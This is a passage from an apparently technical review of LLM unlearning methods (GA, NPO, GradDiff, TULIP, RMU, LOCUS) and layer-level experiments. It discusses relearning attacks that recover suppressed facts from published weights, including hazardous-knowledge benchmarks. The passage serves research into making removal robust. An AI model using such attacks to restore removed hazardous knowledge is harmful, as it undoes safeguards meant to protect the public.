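The first sum contains the effects of changing one layer at a time, and the second contains the interactions between pairs of layers. Suppose each of 32 layers changes its output by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and all the effects point in the same direction. The first sum is then $32\varepsilon$ and the second is $496\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ these are 0.032 and 0.0005, so the interactions hardly matter. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ they are 1.6 and 1.24, so the interactions are comparable to the single-layer effects. Large or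 repeated updates can therefore disrupt a network's computation in a way that no adjustment near the output would repair.

The measurements for GA fit this picture. After 100 requests at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the layers' activations had moved an average distance of about 12 along the original model's two main directions of variation, and relearning reduced this to about 1. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the distance was 133 before relearning and 105 after. The third premise is false for models like the one trained at the higher rate, regardless of what the losses were designed to act on.

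Not all of the unrecovered accuracy loss comes from unlearning, though. After six requests at the higher rate, GradDiff had left forget-set accuracy at 77.0%, and retraining on the forget set lowered it to 61.6%, so relearning itself must have damaged that model. In the same setting, retraining took NPO from 71.6% to 71.2%. Xu and colleagues list this case as easily recoverable, although accuracy did not recover.

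#### The missing baseline

Retraining an unlearned model on the forget set can recover hidden information, but it also teaches the model that data. Several of the models that Xu and colleagues retrained this way ended up above the original accuracy of 78.9%, one of them at 83.8%, so the retraining must have added something. Their relearning speed should be compared with that of a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Deeb and Roger object to relearning tests in general because, without such a baseline, the number of steps cannot distinguish hidden information from information learned afresh.

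Suppose an unlearned model reaches 80% after 20 steps of relearning. If the retrained model reaches 75% in as many steps, most of the recovery is ordinary learning. If it reaches only 30%, the unlearned model must have kept something that helps it relearn. On TOFU the baseline could be high, because a model that has never seen the forget set already predicts most of its tokens. The comparison can also miss retained knowledge. GA may have made the answers so improbable that relearning has to undo this first, and a model that still encodes them could then look slower than one that doesn't.

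Yang and Yeung retrained each candidate model on the forgotten facts and used a fixed pass mark to judge whether it returned to the original model's behaviour on other text. A model trained without those facts, which therefore genuinely lacked them, passed in only 7 of 45 cases. Even the original model, which had never unlearned anything, failed in 31, because the extra training itself changes a model.

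Deeb and Roger avoided reteaching by training on some forgotten facts and testing on others that can't be inferred from them. They divided each forget set into five groups of 157 facts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. For facts learned in pretraining, models unlearned with GradDiff recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. A general tendency to withhold such facts would explain this well, since training on some of them could remove that tendency for all of them.

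For the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, GradDiff's recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2% after the same training, so if the original model scored close to 100%, there was almost nothing left to recover. The specially built model described earlier hid the same kind of facts in its late layers, and the same attack raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%. So the attack can recover birthdays suppressed in late layers, but it recovered little after an ordinary GradDiff run. This suggests that GradDiff's effect was closer to removal than suppression, though the two runs used different retain sets, and Deeb and Roger warn that the attack can miss facts hidden separately in different parts of the network.

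This complicates the four-step argument because most of the layer measurements come from TOFU, where the facts are also fine-tuned. Deeb and Roger, who used only one fine-tuned dataset, suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, the argument is strongest for pretrained knowledge, where fewer of the layer-by-layer tests apply.

Selective and lasting forgetting may also be possible with these losses. Xu and colleagues combined GradDiff with WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights, and made 50 unlearning requests. Forget-set accuracy fell to 27.8%, and later training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But unlearning had also lowered retain-set accuracy by 14 points, and the later training used no forget-set data. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore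 performance.

### When suppression is enough

Some purposes don't require removal. *Position* grants that non-disclosure is often enough when the main risk is users seeing certain content. A company that serves a model through its own interface can stop users from retraining it, and may care only that no prompt makes the model output a home address. Even then, lowering the probability of one wording isn't enough, as "HinaAmeen" shows.

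Publishing the weights changes this, because anyone can then run the attack that recovered 88% of the pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't require removal, since a model could in principle resist every jailbreak and still hold the information. They prefer removal because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to assess, and the failure of some attacks doesn't show that others will fail.

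Suppression is also insufficient when the forget set taught a skill. *Position* gives the example of a model trained without permission on another company's mathematical reasoning traces. GA or NPO could stop the model from reproducing the traces while it still used what it learned from them to solve new problems. A model retrained without the traces would lack whatever part of that ability came from them, but making the traces less probable does not guarantee that the unlearned model loses it too.

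## What happens when late layers are left out of the update

If changes to the late layers cause the superficial forgetting and the damage on other text seen with GA and NPO, keeping those layers out of the update should make forgetting less superficial and reduce the damage. Researchers can freeze the late weights or calculate the loss from an earlier hidden state, so that the layers after it receive no gradient. Experiments from 2026 suggest that unlearning can work without late-layer updates and often does less damage, but most of them also changed the loss or the size of the update.

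### A loss at the layer where the answer has formed

From their grafting experiment, Kim and colleagues concluded that unlearning should disrupt the layers that form an answer and spare the later ones that read it out, since even a retrained model can do the reading out. Their method, TULIP, treats each token $t$ of a forget-set answer separately. At the layer $\hat\ell$ where the logit lens indicates that the token has formed, it applies this loss:

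$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde h \cdot u_t}{\|\tilde h\|\,\|u_t\|}\right)^2\right], \qquad \tilde h = \mathrm{norm}(h_{\hat\ell})$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the normalised hidden state and the token's unembedding row. Layers after $\hat\ell$ aren't used in the calculation, so the forget loss doesn't train them. They can still change, because a retain term penalises any shift in the hidden states of retained text at every layer. That term starts at zero, so the late layers change only to compensate for shifts that the forget loss has caused.

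The loss depends on the unembedding row $u_t$ and the gains of the final norm, and Kim and colleagues don't say whether they froze these weights. If they didn't, training could also lower the loss by rotating $u_t$, which would change the last weights in the network.

Unlike GA's loss, TULIP's also has a stopping point, because its gradient weakens as the cosine shrinks and vanishes when the logit reaches 0. For example, if $\tilde h$ has length 64 and the row has length 1.28, a cosine of 0.2 gives a logit of about 16. Any advantage TULIP has over GA and NPO may therefore come from the loss itself as well as from where it is applied.

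On TOFU's 5% task with Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.89 and a utility of 0.94, compared with 0.24 and 0.86 for NPO, averaged over three runs. (Utility here is the overlap between generated and correct answers on retained authors, real authors and general facts, which differs from TOFU's original score.) TULIP's forgetting also depended less on exact wording. On rephrased questions its forget quality was 0.81, while NPO's fell to 0.06. But rounding the weights to 4 bits cut TULIP's forget quality to 0.30.

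### Moving GradDiff and NPO themselves

In a more relevant experiment, Kim and colleagues keep each method's own objective but apply it at the layer TULIP selects. They give no formula for these losses, but the natural version replaces the model's output probabilities with logit-lens probabilities at that layer. The table shows the results on the same 5% task.

| Method | Utility, original | Utility, moved | Forget quality, original | Forget quality, moved |
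|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.0000000036 | 0.00012 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |

The retrained model has a utility of 0.943, so moving the loss eliminated nearly all of the measured damage. The improvement in forgetting is much less certain. GradDiff's forget quality stayed near zero, far below the conventional threshold of 0.05. NPO's rose by 0.15, but these are single runs, and NPO's score had a standard deviation of 0.17 across three seeds. NPO's utility gain of 0.086 is several times the seed-to-seed variation of about 0.01.

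Forget quality also doesn't measure how much each model forgot, because it is low both for a model that forgot too little and for one that forgot too much. If the original runs forgot too much, a gentler update would improve both scores. Moving the loss may well make the update gentler. For example, NPO's damping weight would shrink once the lens probability had fallen, even if later layers still restored the answer. Comparing the answers' output probabilities after each run would help separate the effect of where the loss is applied from the effect of a smaller update.

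Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of utility to GA's unbounded objective, which could do harm in any layer. The GradDiff result doesn't fit this explanation easily. Its moved loss still rewards ever lower probabilities, at least in form, yet utility returned to the retrained model's level. An unbounded objective is apparently not enough to cause the damage in a run of this length.

### Why suppressing a token affects other text

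One explanation for the damage is that every context ending in the same token uses the same unembedding row. Suppose GA changes the row for "Historical" along the final hidden state $h_f$ of a forget-set question, just enough to lower the logit there by $\delta$. In a retained context with final hidden state $h_r$, the logit then changes by

$$\Delta z_r = -\delta\,\frac{h_f \cdot h_r}{\|h_f\|^2}$$

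If the two states have equal length, the retained logit changes by $-\delta$ times the cosine of the angle between them. For a retained question about another author of historical fiction, the cosine might be 0.8. Lowering the forget-set logit by 5 would then lower the retained one by 4 and divide the token's odds on the retained question by about 55.

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Break the Output Geometry for Large Language Model Unlearning* that some overlap is unavoidable. They found that hidden states producing the same token all have the same component along that token's row. They conclude that simply suppressing the token for a forget-set question must harm the retained contexts that also produce it.

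This shared component alone may do little harm. With a logit of 20 and the same lengths as before, the component along the row is about 15.6, which contributes $(15.6/64)^2$, or 0.06, to the cosine. If the two contexts had nothing else in common, lowering the forget-set logit by 5 would lower the retained one by 0.3 and reduce the odds by about a quarter. Severe damage therefore requires contexts that are similar in other ways, as questions about different authors' genres are.

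Freezing the unembedding wouldn't remove the damage to other contexts that use the same token. *Break the Output Geometry* also reports that the build-up of a token's logit across layers depends more on the token than on the question. Different contexts therefore share some of the computation before the unembedding, and weakening a late value vector that promotes "Historical" would affect every context that activates it. Updating an earlier layer may make it easier to change the answer for one author only. A retain set containing the same token in other contexts would also counteract the damage, whichever layer it comes from.

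### The best fixed layer was near the end

Kim and colleagues also tested TULIP's loss at different depths, using one fixed layer for all tokens each time. Utility stayed stable across most layers, and forget quality was best near the penultimate layer. This suggests that avoiding updates to late layers may not always be best.

A loss at layer 31 of 32 trains layers 1 to 31, so the experiment doesn't show that the penultimate layer is a good place for the weight changes. Kim and colleagues argue that a deeper loss reaches the layers where more of the answers form, but that for answers that form earlier, it also changes the readout layers, which conflicts with the retain term and limits forgetting. Choosing the loss layer separately for each token beat the best fixed layer, and shifting the loss before or after each token's estimated boundary gave worse forget quality. These results also come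 from single runs.

The paper attributes NPO's damage to altered readout layers, which is harder to reconcile with the stable utility. A loss at a fixed late layer also sends gradients through nearly all of those layers, apparently without much harm, so late gradients can't be the whole cause. TULIP's bounded loss may matter, and so may its retain term, which holds hidden states in place at every layer, whereas GradDiff and NPO train only on the correct answers in the retain set.

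### Training one layer at a time

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) changed only one layer at a time during unlearning. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions in seven languages, then tried to make it unlearn chemistry while keeping history and law. They used only English, Spanish and Portuguese for unlearning.

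The main comparison, which included layers 2, 9, 16 and 30, used RMU's random-vector loss, so it doesn't test GA or NPO directly. Two smaller comparisons used methods closer to GA and NPO. One used SimNPO's ordinary output loss. The other used SLUG, which is roughly a one-step GradDiff because it takes a single step that raises the forget loss and lowers the retain loss. This version of SLUG changes only one layer's attention matrices. The table gives accuracy on chemistry, then on history and law, averaged over the seven languages.

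| Trained layer | RMU | SimNPO | SLUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% / 59% | 75% / 59% | 75% / 59% |
| 2 | 1% / 22% | 1% / 55% | – |
| 3 | – | 1% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| 9 | 1% / 55% | 0% / 59% | 0% / 0% |
| 16 | 0% / 57% | – | – |
| 18 | – | 4% / 58% | 42% / 36% |
| 20 | – | – | 35% / 31% |
| 30 | 74% / 59% | 69% / 58% | 75% / 60% |

#### SimNPO and SLUG

The SimNPO results are the most informative for the late-layer claim. SimNPO's loss is defined entirely on the output, yet applying it to a single early layer eliminated nearly all correct chemistry answers, while the same settings at layer 30 had little effect. This is consistent with the large early gradients in Llama-2-7B. The results don't rule out suppression by late layers, since Deeb and Roger's GradDiff run suppressed birth years by updating only the second half of a network, which has much more capacity than one layer near the end.

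The averages make SimNPO look more selective than it was. At layer 9, accuracy on history and law rose by 5 points in the three training languages but fell by 5 points in the other four. The rise suggests that training included the retained questions, although the published loss has no retain term.

SLUG used the same step size at every depth. That step destroyed the model at layers 3 and 9, damaged both subjects at layers 18 and 20, and had almost no effect at layer 30. It could simply have been too large for the early layers and too small for the late ones.

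#### RMU and the logit lens

Under RMU, training layer 30 left the model almost unchanged. The average probability of the correct English chemistry answers under the logit lens was 29.4% both before and after. Training layer 9 or layer 16 reduced it to 1.5% and 2.4% respectively, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the knowledge was gone from the intermediate representations. But changing layer 16 can't affect the hidden state at layer 9, so the drop after training layer 16 must have been measured at layer 16 or later. They report checking layers 9 and 32, so the published figures probably describe layer 32, where the lens shows only the model's output.

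The successful runs also lowered the probability of the correct English answers too far, to about 2%. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model had given them 23%, close to chance for four options. The unlearned model may have been avoiding the correct options, or no longer choosing among the options at all.

The failure at layer 30 may depend on the settings, which Li and colleagues chose for the layers they expected to work. Unlearning at layer 30 still failed when they varied the learning rate, the regularisation and the number of steps, but they don't mention varying the length of the random vector. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so a length that works at layer 9 could be too small at layer 30. Kim and colleagues note that a variant of RMU that adjusts for hidden-state size also works at later layers.

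The effect of RMU did not always vary smoothly with depth either. In Qwen-2.5-7B, average chemistry accuracy fell from 43% to 2% when Li and colleagues trained layer 12, but only to 28% at layer 15 and 16% at layer 19.

GA on all layers, run at a high learning rate, reduced accuracy to 1% on chemistry and 20% on history and law. At a lower learning rate, accuracy was 56% on chemistry and 62% on history and law. RMU at layer 9 did better, with 1% on chemistry and 55% on history and law, but it differs from GA in its loss as well as in the layers it changes. Running GA on layer 9 alone would have been a fairer comparison.

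### Edits concentrated at mid-depth

Das and Roy compared GA on the whole model with LOCUS, which edits only selected modules. LOCUS swaps activations between matched hazardous and harmless questions to find the modules that most affect the correct answer. In Qwen3-8B, this effect was largest in the middle-to-late layers and smaller, but still measurable, in the final ones. LOCUS deletes certain directions from the selected modules' inputs. It then trains about 1% of those modules' weights, using a gradient without the parts that would most affect retained abilities.

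GA and LOCUS caused about the same amount of forgetting. Average accuracy on WMDP's biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions fell from 62.1% to 39.8% under GA and 38.9% under LOCUS. GA did far more damage to performance outside these topics. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell from 67.4% to 56.8% under GA but only to 64.9% under LOCUS. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.4 to 14.9 under GA and 8.9 under LOCUS.

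Das and Roy report that, across five such benchmarks, models retained 87.4% of their utility under GA and 95.8% under LOCUS. Averaging their published benchmark scores gives the same figure for LOCUS but only about 79% for GA, so the real gap may be larger. Models unlearned with LOCUS also regained the hazardous knowledge more slowly during relearning, but still regained a substantial part of it.

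The size of the update explains some of this advantage. When Das and Roy let LOCUS change 5% of the weights in the selected modules instead of 1%, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 41.2% to 38.8%, but retained utility also fell, from 96.1% to 91.8%. This 4.3-point drop in utility is about half the reported gap between LOCUS and GA, even though the selected modules stayed the same.

When Das and Roy intervened on only a few modules, choosing them by their causal effect generally reduced hazardous accuracy more than choosing the same number at random. The random modules weren't specifically late ones, so this control doesn't compare intermediate layers with late layers.

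### Comparing layers at equal forgetting

A bound from Ranjan and colleagues shows why using the same step size in every layer can mislead. A small step of length $\rho$ in one layer can change the forget loss by at most $\rho\|g_f\|$ and the retain loss by at most $\rho\|g_r\|$, where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are that layer's gradients of the two losses.

Suppose both gradients have length 8 in an early layer, while in a late layer the forget gradient has length 2 and the retain gradient length 1. With equal steps, updating the early layer produces up to four times as much forgetting and may do up to eight times as much damage. To change the forget loss by 1, the early layer needs a step of at least 0.125, which can change the retain loss by up to 1. The late layer needs a step of at least 0.5, which can change the retain loss by only up to 0.5. The late layer could therefore be the safer choice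 at equal forgetting, even though it looks ineffective at equal step size. These changes in retain loss are worst cases. If the two gradients are perpendicular, a step along the forget gradient has no first-order effect on the retain loss, however long the retain gradient is.

None of these experiments keeps the ordinary GA or NPO loss at the output and freezes only the late layers. Such a run would need to freeze the last quarter of the network, the final norm and the unembedding for both the forget and retain terms. A second run would freeze an equally large block of early layers. Researchers would then adjust the learning rates until both models gave the forget-set answers the same average probability, and compare the models on utility, resistance to relearning and the Unlearning Depth Score. If updates to the late layers cause shallow forgetting and side effects, freezing those layers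 should improve all three measures, and freezing the early layers should not.
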